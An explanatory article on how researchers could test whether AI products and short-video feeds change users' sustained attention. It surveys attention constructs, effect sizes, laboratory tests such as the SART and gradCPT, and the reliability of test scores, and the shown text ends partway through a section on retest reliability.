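# Testing Whether AI Products Weaken or Strengthen Users' Sustained Attention

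## What is sustained attention, and what would it mean for a product to change it?

Sustained attention is the ability to keep attention on one task for minutes or longer. A lorry driver on an empty motorway depends on it, and so does a student in the second hour of an exam. The classic laboratory tests date from the 1940s and copied jobs such as radar monitoring, in which someone watches for a rare event. People do worse the longer a test goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and Robison (2022), in *Abrupt vs. gradual visual onsets in go/no-go sustained attention tasks*, counts it among the most robust effects in cognitive psychology.

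Many people now suspect that video feeds and chatbots weaken sustained attention, and some developers hope their products could strengthen it. Both are claims that using a product causes a change in the user. To test either claim, researchers first have to specify what is expected to change and how long the change is expected to last. People discussing these effects in public usually don't specify either one.

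### Staying on a task and resisting a distraction

Attention can decline gradually over time, as the radar operator's does, or fluctuate from the first minute. *A Nomothetic Span Approach to the Construct Validation of Sustained Attention Consistency* (Welhaf and Kane, 2023) focuses on fluctuation, with everyday examples such as sending an e-mail without the attachment. A lapse is a moment when attention leaves the task. Researchers can detect lapses through errors or unusually slow responses, or by interrupting people to ask whether their minds had wandered.

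Attention control is the related ability to keep to a goal and resist distraction or habit. Burgoyne and Engle (2020) list several other names for it, including executive attention and cognitive control.

Suppose someone is proofreading a forty-page contract in a quiet room, with no phone nearby. By page thirty, they are missing errors such as "form" where the text should say "from". Their sustained attention has declined, even though nothing distracted them. If a phone on the desk buzzed every few minutes, they would need attention control to stay focused even on page three, while still fresh. The two abilities overlap, because even in the quiet room the proofreader has to override the strong habit of reading for meaning and mentally correcting the spelling. A long, dull task can therefore draw on attention control without any outside distraction.

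A user's intention matters when judging how a product affects their attention. *The Meaning of Attention Control* (Oberauer, 2024) defines control of attention by what a person intends to do right now. When a phone buzzes while someone is working on an article, the alert distracts them because they also have a standing goal of keeping up with their messages. Control succeeds if they stay on the article and fails if their eyes and thoughts go to the phone against their intention. But if they decide the message matters more and pick up the phone, their attention is following their current goal, so control hasn't failed. They may regret the decision later, and Oberauer would call it a failure of self-control, because their current goal had drifted from their long-term ones. If someone hasn't yet decided what to do, the difference between controlled and distracted attention is undefined.

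A record of what people did on a device is not enough to identify a failure of attention control, because it leaves out what they meant to do. An app could also make people more distractible without weakening any ability, just by making its alerts matter more to them.

### What "shorter attention spans" runs together

People often talk about "attention span", but it is rarely measured, as Simon, Gallen and colleagues (2023) note in *Quantifying attention span across the lifespan*. They proposed measuring it as the longest unbroken stretch of accurate and steady responding on a dull computer task, which came to about 76 seconds in young adults. A better-known figure comes from Gloria Mark, who studies human-computer interaction at the University of California, Irvine, and has logged how long people stay on one screen before switching to another. In a podcast interview with Cara Capuano, Mark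 gave averages of about two and a half minutes in 2003, 75 seconds in 2012 and 47 seconds in recent years.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people give up on a problem. These are three different quantities, and a headline writer could call any of them "attention span".

Mark's figures are the easiest to misread. A writer who alternates between a draft and the paper it discusses switches screens constantly while working on one thing. When Mark grouped screens into projects, people stayed on a project for about ten and a half minutes. According to what Mark told Capuano, the popular figure of 40 seconds is also a median, whereas the 2003 figure of two and a half minutes was an average. A few long stretches raise an average but barely change a median, so comparing the two exaggerates the fall. Mark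 also told Traverso (2026), for *The average attention span has shrunk to roughly 40 seconds*, that the logs do not measure how long people can focus under ideal conditions.

At least four things could explain why someone who used to finish novels now puts them down after five pages.

Users' attentional capacity may have fallen. Capacity is what people can do when trying, as distinct from what they choose to do or do while distracted. To show a loss of capacity, a researcher would need to test readers in a quiet room, with the product out of reach and the readers doing their best, and show that they scored worse than they would have had they not used the product. These scores are a poor guide to everyday behaviour, and the reverse is also true. For instance, how fast a supermarket cashier can scan groceries under test has little to do with how fast that cashier usually scans. So people could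 spend less time on a screen before switching without any loss of capacity, and there is some sign that this is happening. *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* (Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig, 2023) found that scores on one pencil-and-paper concentration test did not change in children and rose modestly in adults between 1990 and 2021, though the adult rise disappeared in one robustness check.

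The reader may instead be distracted by a phone lying next to the novel. The evidence for this would be that they do worse while the phone buzzes and as well as ever once somebody takes it away. That pattern would not be evidence of lasting damage to their attention. Distraction can still be a serious harm, since a driver with no lasting impairment can crash while looking at a message for three seconds.

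The reader may instead have less persistence, the willingness to keep working at a hard task before giving up. Testing this requires hard material and a way to quit without penalty. Liu and colleagues gave people fraction problems with a "skip" button, told them that wrong answers carried no penalty, and paid them the same however many they got right, so that skipping was a choice. They treat skipping as a measure of motivation that is independent of ability. That seems a little strong, because a person who doesn't know how to start a problem has more reason to skip it. Researchers therefore need to measure people's ability beforehand, and Liu and colleagues added a short pretest in their second experiment.

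Finally, the reader may just like novels less than they used to. A preference for short content is about what people choose when nobody has set them a task, so the evidence would be free choices between long and short things, together with a check that the same people can still read for an hour, and push through a difficult chapter, when they have a reason to. Without that check, a study couldn't distinguish a change of taste from a loss of ability. A mass shift in taste towards fifteen-second clips may be bad in itself, but attention tests can't settle that question.

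### During use, an hour later, weeks later

Effects also differ in how long they last, as they do with alcohol. Being drunk, being hung over and having a damaged liver are separate conditions, and a doctor would not infer one from another.

Effects during use are those present while the product is running or within reach. Examples include distraction by the buzzing phone and the improvement a chatbot makes to its user's essay while the chatbot is open.

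A session's effects on attention may persist an hour after it ends. One proposed mechanism is attention residue, in which some of a person's thinking stays with the old task after they change to a new one. Mark compares this to the faint ink left on an erased whiteboard. *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory* applies the idea to short videos, where attention would linger on the last clip and leave less for whatever comes next. Tiredness or a changed mood could produce the same result. A test given straight after a session detects such effects but can't show whether they would last until the next day.

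When people say a product has damaged or trained the mind, they usually mean an effect that remains after weeks without the product. To detect such an effect, researchers have to get people to stop using the product, wait, and then test them. The wait makes these studies expensive, and participants tend to start using their phones again.

Finding no deficit after several weeks' abstinence would not show that a product is harmless to attention. If half an hour of clips reduced concentration for only the following hour, someone who scrolled on the train to work every morning would start each working day with worse concentration, for years, yet score normally after a month's break. People more often make the opposite mistake of treating a worse score ten minutes after viewing as evidence of lasting harm.

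### Two kinds of exposure

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products each user sees. On a short-video platform, it serves a constantly changing series of clips, each a few seconds to a few minutes long and picked to suit the viewer, who has almost nothing to do. *Does short-video addiction among college students contribute to sleep disorders?* also describes intermittent reinforcement, in which rewarding items arrive unpredictably, so any swipe might bring one.

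Users bring a task to conversational AI (a chatbot or assistant built on a language model), and the system does part of the thinking. A feed instead competes with the task for the user's time. Researchers would therefore look for a feed's effects in distraction, taste and perhaps the ability to settle down afterwards, and for a chatbot's effects in persistence and in what people can do without help.

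Exposure is also harder to measure for a chatbot than for a feed. Minutes per day is a tolerable measure for a feed, but it is much less useful for a chatbot because it treats ten minutes of copying answers the same as ten minutes of being questioned by a tutor.

### How a product might do harm or good

Everything in this part is a hypothesis. Each route is plausible, which is a much weaker thing than being established.

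The simplest way for a product to harm sustained attention is to interrupt the user. *Digital distraction and adolescent development*, a 2026 review, calls this the distraction hypothesis, in which alerts take some of a person's limited attention away from the main task and performance suffers. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* cites an experiment in which interruptions of only 2.8 seconds increased errors on a step-by-step task. But Mark observed that people interrupt themselves about as often as something outside interrupts them, which suggests that silencing a phone would prevent only some interruptions.

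Another possible cause is rapid switching between rewards. A feed always supplies the next item, so the viewer reacts and never has to prepare. *Swiping Disrupts Switching* offers preliminary evidence that a short session makes people temporarily worse at using advance warning to prepare for a change of task. A stronger version of the idea is that years of this make reacting a habit, but a test after one brief session can't show whether that happens.

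Handing effort to a tool may also affect attention. Liu and colleagues suggest that AI assistance teaches people to expect immediate answers and deprives them of the experience of working through difficulty. These are separate mechanisms: changed expectations should make people give up sooner on all sorts of hard tasks, whereas missed practice alone should mainly affect the skill they did not practise.

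A product may also weaken attention by displacing sleep and exercise, and this effect could be important. *Association of Short-Form Video Use With Attention Control and Sleep Quality* cites research linking screen use at night with falling asleep later. People concentrate badly when they are tired, whatever kept them up. If lost sleep and exercise account for most of the harm, an hour of clips at noon should be nearly harmless, and an hour of television at one in the morning should be as harmful as an hour of clips at that time.

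Some of the ways a product could help are the reverse of these. For example, it could hold back alerts or deliver them in batches. *Children, Cell Phones, and Reading Comprehension* describes a study of 221 American students who reported more inattention when their phone alerts were on than when they were off. The inattention was self-reported, and the students knew which condition they were in. Even if the benefit is real, holding back alerts probably restores attention that the alerts had disrupted, without increasing the user's underlying capacity.

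A tutoring system could require effort from students instead of replacing it. Liu and colleagues compare such a system with a human mentor, who adjusts the help to the student and sometimes gives none. This is awkward for developers because a tool that withholds answers is less pleasant to use, and users can switch to one that doesn't.

Or a product could train attention directly, as exercise trains a muscle. The psychologist Amishi Jha argued to Traverso that mindfulness can do this, at twelve minutes a day, four days a week. Burgoyne and Engle are much less hopeful about "brain training" in general, because people get better at the exercises they practise but not at thinking more broadly.

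A product can affect sustained attention in several ways at once, some of them opposing. For example, an assistant that reads and answers a worker's messages removes interruptions but also takes over some of the worker's thinking. Nobody can work out the net effect from the product's description.

### Randomised trials and the size of an effect

Comparing heavy users of a product with light users does not give the net effect either. People who already find it hard to concentrate may be drawn to feeds, so a feed could look harmful even if it had no effect. A randomised trial deals with this by assigning each participant at random either to the product or to a control group, which does without it or gets something else. With enough participants, the two groups will be much alike at the start in age, sleep, temperament and everything nobody thought to measure. If their scores later differ by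 more than chance would explain, the assignment caused the difference.

A trial's conclusions depend on what its control group does. *Swiping Disrupts Switching* compared short clips with a documentary and with no video. Without the documentary, a reader could not tell whether any effect came from the short clips in particular or from watching video in general.

Researchers need a common unit for such differences, since one test counts errors and another counts milliseconds. The usual one is the standardised effect size, d, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. Suppose that after a month the control group averages 80 points on an attention test and the feed group averages 78, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. Then

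d = (78 − 80) / 10 = −0.2

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the effect is 0.2 and scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the feed group scores at about the 42nd percentile of the control group, rather than the 50th. A randomly chosen person from the control group will score higher than a randomly chosen person from the feed group about 56 times in 100.

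The value of d depends on how much people's scores vary, as well as on the size of the gap. The same two-point gap among people who are more alike, with a standard deviation of 5, gives a d of −0.4, although nobody has lost more points. Because d describes averages, a two-point gap could mean that everybody in the feed group lost two points, or that one person in ten lost twenty and the rest lost none.

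## Which tests measure sustained attention and attention control?

The points in that example came from an imaginary test. Real attention tests count missed letters, measure response times in milliseconds, or count presses of a key that people should have left alone, so a developer's choice of test determines which kinds of change a study can detect. Most of these tests are deliberately boring because a task that held people's interest would require little sustained attention and expose few lapses.

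In 1948, Norman Mackworth introduced the first test modelled on radar monitoring. People watched a pointer tick round a blank clock face for two hours and responded whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* reports that performance dropped after about half an hour. Few app users would sit through a two-hour test, and the tests in common use now last between 90 seconds and about 20 minutes.

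### Waiting for a stopwatch to start

The psychomotor vigilance task is the simplest of these tests. In the standard version, a participant watches a box on a screen for ten minutes. After a random wait of 2 to 10 seconds, a millisecond counter starts running, and the participant presses a button as fast as possible to stop it. The stopped counter shows the reaction time, and then the next wait begins. The participant presses the button roughly 80 times in total.

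A response slower than 500 milliseconds counts as a lapse. *Effects of total sleep deprivation on performance* used two main scores, the number of lapses and the average response speed, where speed is one divided by reaction time. Averaging speeds instead of reaction times keeps a single ten-second delay among 80 ordinary responses from distorting the average. *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent* also counted responses slower than three seconds and treated them as brief episodes of sleep, because people's eyes are closed in about 95% of them.

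Sleep researchers like the task because lost sleep strongly affects performance on it. If a video feed harms attention mainly by keeping people up late, the task will probably show the harm, but the score alone can't show whether the feed did anything beyond delaying bedtime. The task also draws little on attention control, since there is hardly anything to resist.

Ten minutes is long for a daily test, so researchers have made shorter versions. In *The Role of Sleep Patterns from Childhood to Adolescence in Vigilant Attention*, schoolchildren took a three-minute version on an iPad three times a day. People respond faster on the short test, so some researchers lower the threshold for a lapse to 355 milliseconds, though the iPad study kept 500. *The 3-Minute Psychomotor Vigilance Test Demonstrates Inadequate Convergent Validity* found that scores on the short version do not track scores on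 the long one well enough. A lapse count is hard to interpret without knowing the test's length and threshold.

### Pressing for almost everything

In the original continuous performance test, letters appear one after another and people press a key only for a target letter, often X. They rarely need to respond, so there is little behaviour to score. The Conners version, which clinicians use in assessing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), reverses the rule, and people press for every letter except X. In *Neuropsychological correlates of ADHD*, young people took it as six blocks of 60 letters, shown at varying speeds, over about 20 minutes. The software scores missed letters (omission errors), presses on X (commission errors), reaction time and its variability, and compares each with norms.

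Reversing the rule gives researchers a response they can time every second or two. It also makes pressing a habit, which the participant has to override whenever an X appears. These tests therefore measure sustained attention and attention control together.

The Sustained Attention to Response Task, or SART, does the same with digits. People press for every digit from 1 to 9 except 3. In the version in *The effect of transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation on vigilance*, each digit appears for 250 milliseconds, then a symbol replaces it for 900 milliseconds. The test lasts five minutes and includes 25 threes and 200 other digits. *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task* reports that people typically press for 30–50% of the threes and fail to press for 5–10% of the other digits.

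The name SART covers quite different tests. *Longitudinal Study on Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART)*, which drew on a population study of older people in Ireland, showed participants the digits 1 to 9 in order 23 times. Every 3 came straight after a 2, so an alert participant had about a second's warning. When the digits are shuffled, participants get no warning.

A wrong press on a 3 could mean that the person's mind had wandered, or only that they were going fast. People who press faster make more wrong presses, and psychologists disagree about how much of the error rate reflects inattention. In an online experiment, Robison randomly assigned people to see digits that appeared abruptly for 300 milliseconds or digits that faded in and out. Each person saw 720 digits over about 14 minutes. People pressed wrongly on about 59% of threes when the digits appeared abruptly and 43% when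 they faded. The two groups missed about as many of the other digits and had equally steady reaction times, so Robison attributed the extra errors to a shift towards speed. In another experiment, he left the abrupt digits on screen for a full second, and both groups pressed wrongly on about 41% of threes.

So changing how the digits appeared moved the error rate by 16 points, apparently without making anyone less attentive. Similarly, if an hour of swiping in a product made people hastier but no less attentive, their SART errors would rise, which would look like damaged attention. *Enhancing SART Validity by Statistically Controlling Speed-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (Seli, Jonker and colleagues, 2013) proposes corrections for speed that researchers can apply even to data they have already published. A report of SART errors is incomplete without reaction times.

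### gradCPT, step by step

The gradual-onset continuous performance task, gradCPT, removes the flash by dissolving each picture into the next. Researchers have used it in a trial that blocked the internet on people's phones. Volunteers in All of Us, a large American health study, also take it on their own devices. *Overview of the Gradual Onset Continuous Performance Task (City or Mountain)*, by Strong and Price, documents that version in enough detail to rebuild it.

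The participant presses for cities and does nothing for mountains. Practice has three rounds. The first has six still pictures, half of them mountains, and the participant repeats any picture they get wrong until they get it right. In the second, ten pictures fade slowly into one another, taking 2.4 seconds each, with feedback after every one. The third has 20 pictures at full speed and no feedback.

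The scored test then shows 300 round greyscale photographs, matched for brightness and contrast, with a new one every 800 milliseconds. Each picture fades in as the previous one fades out, so two are nearly always on screen, and their visibilities add up to 100%. Of the 300 pictures, 268 (89.3%) show cities and 32 (10.7%) show mountains, so a mountain appears every 7.5 seconds on average. The sequence lasts four minutes and is the same for everyone.

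Robison points out that because the pictures fade into each other, a press between two of them could be a slow response to the old one or a very quick response to the new one. Researchers therefore need a rule for deciding which it was.

#### The d-prime score

The main score is d-prime, which measures how well the participant tells cities from mountains. It comes from signal detection theory. Suppose each picture gives the viewer some amount of evidence that it shows a city. Cities usually give more than mountains, but both vary, so the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves. The viewer presses whenever the evidence passes a personal cut-off. D-prime is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, and the formula is

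d′ = z(share of cities pressed) − z(share of mountains pressed)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Half is 0, 98% is 2.054 and 25% is −0.674. A participant who presses for 98% of the cities, and wrongly for 25% of the mountains, scores

d′ = 2.054 + 0.674 = 2.73

If the same person wrongly presses for only 20% of the mountains, z for the mountains becomes −0.842 and the score rises by 0.17 to 2.90. With 32 mountains, the drop from 25% to 20% is fewer than two wrong presses, so a distraction such as a ringing doorbell could cancel the gain. Correct presses for cities falling from 98% to 97%, which is under three extra misses, lowers the score by the same 0.17. These accidents mostly average out in a comparison between two groups of several hundred people, but a change of that size is useless for judging one user after one test.

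The formula doesn't work for someone who catches every city, because z for 100% is infinite. Researchers usually handle this by counting half a miss instead of zero.

D-prime has an advantage over a plain count of mistakes because it allows for haste. A second participant who is quicker to press might respond to 99.3% of cities but also to 40% of mountains. This participant makes about 13 wrong presses instead of eight, but d-prime is 2.71, practically the same. The difference appears in bias, which is half the sum of the two z-values. With the sign Strong and Price use, where positive values mean a readiness to press, bias is 0.69 for the first participant and 1.10 for the second.

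Two more scores come from reaction times to cities, the median and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If two people both average 600 milliseconds, with standard deviations of 90 and 180, their coefficients are 0.15 and 0.30. Researchers usually read a higher coefficient as a sign of attention drifting in and out.

#### Flags for bad data

Nobody supervises people who take the test at home, so the All of Us software flags a result if the participant went 75 pictures in a row (one minute) without pressing, missed more than half of the cities, or had pictures that stayed on screen for over 1.6 seconds each and added up to more than a minute. These long displays are a sign that the person had switched to another tab or app. Fewer than 1% of 24,858 participants had any flag.

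The other 99% weren't necessarily concentrating. The guidelines are meant to catch extreme cases, and Strong and Price leave it to researchers to decide whom to exclude. Someone who spent 40 seconds answering a message halfway through would pass all three checks, and so would someone who pressed for every picture, which gives a d-prime of zero. Robison set a stricter cutoff for his longer online test with digits, requiring people to press for at least 75% of the digits that called for it, and dropped 18 people from one experiment and 21 from another. A developer has to set the cutoff before seeing the data. If the product makes people more likely to wander off during a test, dropping everyone who wandered off would remove the effect that the study was designed to find.

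#### Scores by age

Fortenbaugh and colleagues gave the test to 10,430 people over the internet and published the results in 2015. According to Strong and Price's summary, d-prime rose steeply between the ages of 10 and 16, then slowly until about 43, and then slowly declined. The steadiness of reaction times followed the same pattern. From about 15 onwards, older participants responded more slowly and were more cautious about pressing.

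These were different people of different ages, tested once, so some of the pattern may reflect when they were born or who volunteers for online tests. Still, a 12-year-old's score would probably rise over a year with or without an app, and only a control group can show whether the app changed the size of the rise. Age can also affect scores on two tests in opposite ways. *Age differences in sustained attention tasks*, a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies), found that older adults make fewer wrong presses than younger ones on the SART but respond more slowly. SART errors alone would therefore suggest that older adults have better attention, whereas d-prime on gradCPT has begun to decline by the mid-forties. Older adults' caution probably explains much of this difference between the tests.

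Equipment and incentives also affect scores. Strong and Price found that people score higher with a keyboard than on a touchscreen, so a user who switches from a laptop to a phone between tests could score lower without any loss of attention. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* found that people's performance held up better during gradCPT when they could earn money. Scores therefore depend partly on how hard people try, and a group that is fed up with a study may score worse for that reason alone.

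Every test so far samples attention only when somebody presses, or fails to press, a button. In *cpCST*, MacKay-Brandt, Garcia-Barnett and colleagues (2025) tried to measure it continuously. Participants tilt a controller for ten minutes to keep a drifting disc in the middle of a screen, and the disc's position is recorded 30 times a second. The researchers set the difficulty at 30% of the level at which each person loses control of the disc, so that people with slow hands aren't at a disadvantage. The design is clever, but it needs a custom-built controller, which rules it out for testing users at home.

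### Tests of resisting the wrong response

Tests of attention control set up a conflict between what people have to do and what comes naturally. In the Stroop task, a participant sees the word "BLUE" in red ink and has to name the ink color, but most adults can't help reading the word. In the flanker task, the participant reports which way the middle arrow in a row points, and the arrows on either side may point the other way. The Simon task uses one arrow, which might point left but appear on the right of the screen.

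The classic score is the difference between two reaction times. If someone takes 700 milliseconds to respond when a word and its ink color conflict and 600 when they match, the Stroop effect is 100 milliseconds. The subtraction is meant to remove the person's general speed and leave the delay caused by the conflict. Nearly everyone shows this delay, so these tasks are excellent for demonstrating that conflict slows people down. They are much worse at ranking individuals, because the subtraction also removes most of what differs consistently between people.

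The antisaccade task is scored without subtracting one result from another. In the version that Burgoyne, Tsukahara and colleagues (2023) used in *Nature and measurement of attention control*, the participant looks at a cross in the middle of the screen. After one or two seconds, an asterisk flashes on one side for a tenth of a second. A letter, Q or O, then appears on the opposite side for a tenth of a second before symbols cover it. Anyone who looks at the asterisk misses the letter. The score is the share of 72 letters identified correctly, and guessing gets half of them right on average.

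Burgoyne and colleagues call this a gold-standard measure, but it fits badly on a phone. They placed the letter 12.3 degrees of visual angle from the centre. On a phone held 30 centimetres from the face, the letter would be about 6.5 centimetres to either side of the centre, which is off the screen when the phone is upright.

The stop-signal task measures how quickly people can cancel an action they have already begun. In *Convergent Validity of Experimental Cognitive Tests in a Large Community Sample*, participants pressed one arrow key for an X and another for an O. On a quarter of trials, a tone sounded shortly after the letter, and they had to stop themselves from pressing a key. The software played the tone later after each success, which makes stopping harder, and earlier after each failure. *The reliability paradox* describes a version in which the delay between letter and tone starts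 at 250 milliseconds and changes in steps of 50. Because of these adjustments, everyone fails to stop on about half of the tone trials, so the score has to come from the delay.

Researchers can't observe the moment when a person cancels a press, so they calculate it. *Elevated alcohol consumption following alcohol cue exposure* describes the method. Suppose a participant has 144 ordinary trials and fails to stop on half of the trials with a tone. The researcher ranks the 144 reaction times and takes the 72nd fastest, say 460 milliseconds. The person could cancel only presses that would have come later than that, so the cancelling must have finished about 460 milliseconds after the letter. If the tone came on average 240 milliseconds after the letter, stopping took 460 − 240 = 220 milliseconds. This reasoning fails if people learn to delay their presses to wait for the tone, which is hard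 to prevent when no experimenter is in the room.

#### The Squared tasks

Burgoyne and colleagues designed three replacements for the classic conflict tasks, called Stroop Squared, Flanker Squared and Simon Squared. Each puts conflict in the answers as well as the question. In Stroop Squared, the participant might see the word "RED" in blue above two answers, the words "RED" and "BLUE", each printed in either colour. The right answer is the one whose meaning matches the colour of the top word, so the participant has to ignore what the top word means and what colour the answers are. In Flanker Squared, participants pick the answer whose middle arrow points the same way as the outer arrows of the top row. Simon Squared shows an arrow, with the words "LEFT" and "RIGHT" as answers, and any of the three can appear on the wrong side of the screen.

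All three tests have the same timing. People read the instructions, practise for 30 seconds, see their score, read the instructions again, and then have 90 seconds to earn as many points as they can. The score is the number of correct answers minus the number of wrong ones, so random clicking averages zero. A running score, a countdown and sounds make the tests feel more like games. Four kinds of trial appear equally often, ranging from no conflict to conflict in both the question and the answers.

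Each test's score is the number of right answers in 90 seconds minus the number of mistakes. The tests are free and run in a web browser. Burgoyne and colleagues gave them to more than 600 people, some online and some in a laboratory. The online participants were aged 18 to 35, lived in the United States and used Windows computers, so the results provide little evidence about older people or tablet users. The scoring also favors people who read and click quickly, an advantage the old subtraction was supposed to remove.

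### Asking people, and logging what they do

Laboratory tasks measure what people do over a few minutes when asked to concentrate. Other methods study attention in conditions closer to ordinary life, but give researchers less control.

A mind-wandering probe interrupts a task to find out where the participant's thoughts were just beforehand. If someone answers "elsewhere" to 8 probes out of 20, the score is 40%. Probes can catch lapses that have no visible effect on performance, such as a daydream during a run of easy digits, but they depend on people noticing their daydreams and admitting to them. *A multimodal analysis of sustained attention in younger and older adults* (Robison et al., 2022) describes a robust finding that older adults report less mind wandering than younger ones. If mind wandering is a failure of control, as many psychologists believe, one would expect the reverse. Older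 people may really daydream less during dull experiments, perhaps because they care more about doing well, or they may be less inclined to report it.

Questionnaires cover weeks or months of everyday behavior, more than any four-minute test can. The long-established Cognitive Failures Questionnaire, for example, has 25 questions on how often people do things like miss a signpost or reread a page because their mind was elsewhere. But the answers reflect what people believe about themselves, and the belief that phones ruin concentration is now very common. Someone who has just spent a month off social media for a study may report better attention because they expect it to have improved.

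Experience sampling falls between the two. People get short questions on their phones at intervals during the day about what they are doing and how focused they feel. Their answers cover the last few minutes, which are easier to remember than the last six months. However, people who are deep in work may ignore the prompt, and answering it interrupts them.

Device logs don't rely on self-report. Software records which window or app is in front and for how long, and it can do so for weeks without interrupting anyone. In *Neurotics Can't Focus*, Mark, Iqbal and colleagues (2016) got the familiar median of 40 seconds by logging 40 office workers this way for two working weeks.

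For Gloria Mark's earlier figures, researchers followed office workers in person and timed what they did. In an interview with Gallup, Mark reported an average of 3 minutes 5 seconds on any one event and 2 minutes 11 seconds on any one device, counting desk phones and paper documents as devices. The figures left out formal meetings, because people in them couldn't leave. An observer can see someone turn from the computer to a printed page or a colleague, which logging software would record as unbroken attention to one window. But the software catches half-second switches between tabs that an observer would miss. Some of the fall from minutes to seconds could come from this change of method, although Mark told Capuano that two other researchers who measured screen time got averages of 44 and 50 seconds.

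Logs are the cheapest data for a developer and the easiest to read too much into. They don't record what users meant to do, and they usually cover only the company's own product, so a person who closes an app after 20 seconds may have gone back to work or straight to another feed.

### The measures side by side

The durations for Stroop, flanker, stop-signal and antisaccade are rough, because researchers vary the number of trials.

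| Test | Construct | Duration | Main score | Repeated remote use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychomotor vigilance task | Sustained attention, especially alertness | 10 minutes (short version 3) | Lapses; response speed | Fair. Simple but tedious; short and long versions are not interchangeable |
| Conners continuous performance test | Sustained attention and holding back | About 20 minutes | Missed letters; presses on X | Poor. Too long for frequent use |
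| SART | Sustained attention and overriding a habit | 4–5 minutes | Wrong presses on the rare digit | Fair. Needs a correction for speed |
| gradCPT | Sustained attention and overriding a habit | 4 minutes plus practice | d-prime | Good, if people keep to one device |
| Stroop and flanker | Attention control | 5–10 minutes | Difference in reaction time | Poor for tracking individuals, though easy to run |
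| Stop-signal | Cancelling an action | About 10 minutes | Stop-signal reaction time | Poor. People can learn to wait for the tone |
| Antisaccade | Attention control | About 5 minutes | Share of letters correct | Fair on a computer, unsuitable for phones |
| Squared tasks | Attention control | Under 3 minutes each | Right answers minus wrong ones | Good, if people keep to one device |
| Mind-wandering probes | Lapses that people notice | Seconds each, within another task | Share of probes off task | Fair. Depends on candour |
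| Questionnaires | Beliefs about everyday lapses | A few minutes | Total score | Easy, but open to expectancy effects |
| Experience sampling | Focus in daily life, as reported | Seconds per prompt, over days | Average rating or share of prompts off task | Good, though busy people skip prompts |
| Device logs | Switching behaviour | Days or weeks | Time on a screen before switching | Easy, but no measure of ability |

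## How far can the scores be trusted?

Someone who takes any of these tests twice will usually get two different scores, even if their attention hasn't changed. A test is reliable if it ranks the same people in much the same order when they take it again, and valid if its scores reflect the ability it is supposed to measure. More reliability isn't always better for a developer, because some of the least reliable attention tests are among the best at showing that something affects people in general.

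### Reliability as a share of variance

Researchers usually measure reliability with the intraclass correlation. They test a group twice and divide the variance of the scores (the standard deviation squared) into three parts:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance)

The variance between people comes from differences that persist from one session to the next. The variance between sessions comes from shifts that affect the whole group, such as a gain from practice. Error variance is the rest, where some people's scores rise and others' fall with no pattern.

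Suppose the variance between people is 60 and the other two parts are 10 and 30. Reliability is then 60/100, or .60. If the same test were given to people who are much more alike, so that the variance between them was only 20, reliability would fall to 20/60, or .33, even though the test's errors were unchanged.

By convention .4 is moderate, .6 is good and .8 is excellent. Some researchers who develop treatments ask for at least .7.

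### The reliability paradox

For *The reliability paradox*, Craig Hedge, Georgina Powell and Petroc Sumner of Cardiff University gave four tasks to two groups of students, one of 50 and one of 62, and repeated them three weeks later. Each task had 600 or 720 trials per session, far more than most app users would put up with. In the go/no-go task, which resembles the SART, students pressed for three letters and held back for a fourth.

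| Score | Reliability, first group | Reliability, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Flanker cost (extra time when the arrows conflict) | .40 | .57 |
| Stroop cost (extra time when word and colour conflict) | .60 | .66 |
| Stop-signal reaction time | .36 | .49 |
| Wrong presses in the go/no-go task | .76 | .76 |

No score on these four tasks had a reliability as high as .8. An impulsiveness questionnaire completed by the same students had reliabilities between .70 and .89. The groups were small, so each figure is rough. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the flanker's reliability of .40 runs from .12 to .61.

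Yet these are some of the most reproducible effects in psychology. When several laboratories repeated the same experiments in a project called Many Labs 3, the Stroop effect appeared every time. The psychologists Julia Haaf and Jeffrey Rouder put it as "everybody Stroops". If everybody slows down by a similar amount, the effect is easy to find in any group, but the scores give little basis for ranking people.

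The flanker results show how this happens. In the first group, a student's flanker cost had a typical error of 15 milliseconds. Ignoring any shift between sessions, the reliability of .40 implies that students' underlying costs had a standard deviation of only about 12 milliseconds, which is smaller than the error. Reaction times on trials where all the arrows agreed had a larger typical error, 24 milliseconds, but students' underlying speeds had a standard deviation of about 40 milliseconds, so reliability was .74.

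Hedge and colleagues think experimenters have, in effect, selected for tasks whose effects vary little from person to person, because they want as little of this variation as possible and reuse the tasks that achieve it.

### What subtraction does to a score

Subtracting one reaction time from another lowers reliability further. Burgoyne and colleagues report that in their laboratory, the reliability of performance is typically about .90 for both matching and conflicting Stroop trials, and the two correlate at about .80.

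Suppose two scores correlate at .80 and each has a variance of 100, of which 90 reflects stable differences between people and 10 is error. The variance of the difference between the scores is 100 + 100 − 2 × 80 = 40. The errors are independent, so their variances add up to 20. The remaining 20 reflects stable differences, which gives the difference a reliability of 20/40, or .50. If the two original scores had reliabilities of .80 instead, the difference would have a reliability of zero.

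Burgoyne and colleagues also write that a reliability of .50 means only 25% of the variance reflects the ability of interest. This seems to be a mistake, because reliability is already a share of variance. The figure should be 50%, which is still low.

Attention tasks other than Stroop and flanker have the same problem. *The applicability of a cueing paradigm to study individual differences* measured how quickly performance declines with distance from the spot a person is attending to. The raw scores had retest correlations above .6 over two weeks, but the slope calculated from them had a correlation of only .27. In *Measuring the Performance of Attention Networks with the Dalhousie Computerized Attention Battery*, 96 young adults took seven attention tasks twice, a day apart, and their raw reaction times had reliabilities of .72 to .87.

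Researchers can avoid subtraction, as the Squared tasks do, but general speed then affects the score. A video feed that made people sleepy and slow would lower their scores even if it didn't affect their attention control.

### Two halves of one session, or two sessions

The Squared tasks have an average internal consistency of .95, measured across parts of one sitting, and an average retest reliability of .67, measured across sittings on different days.

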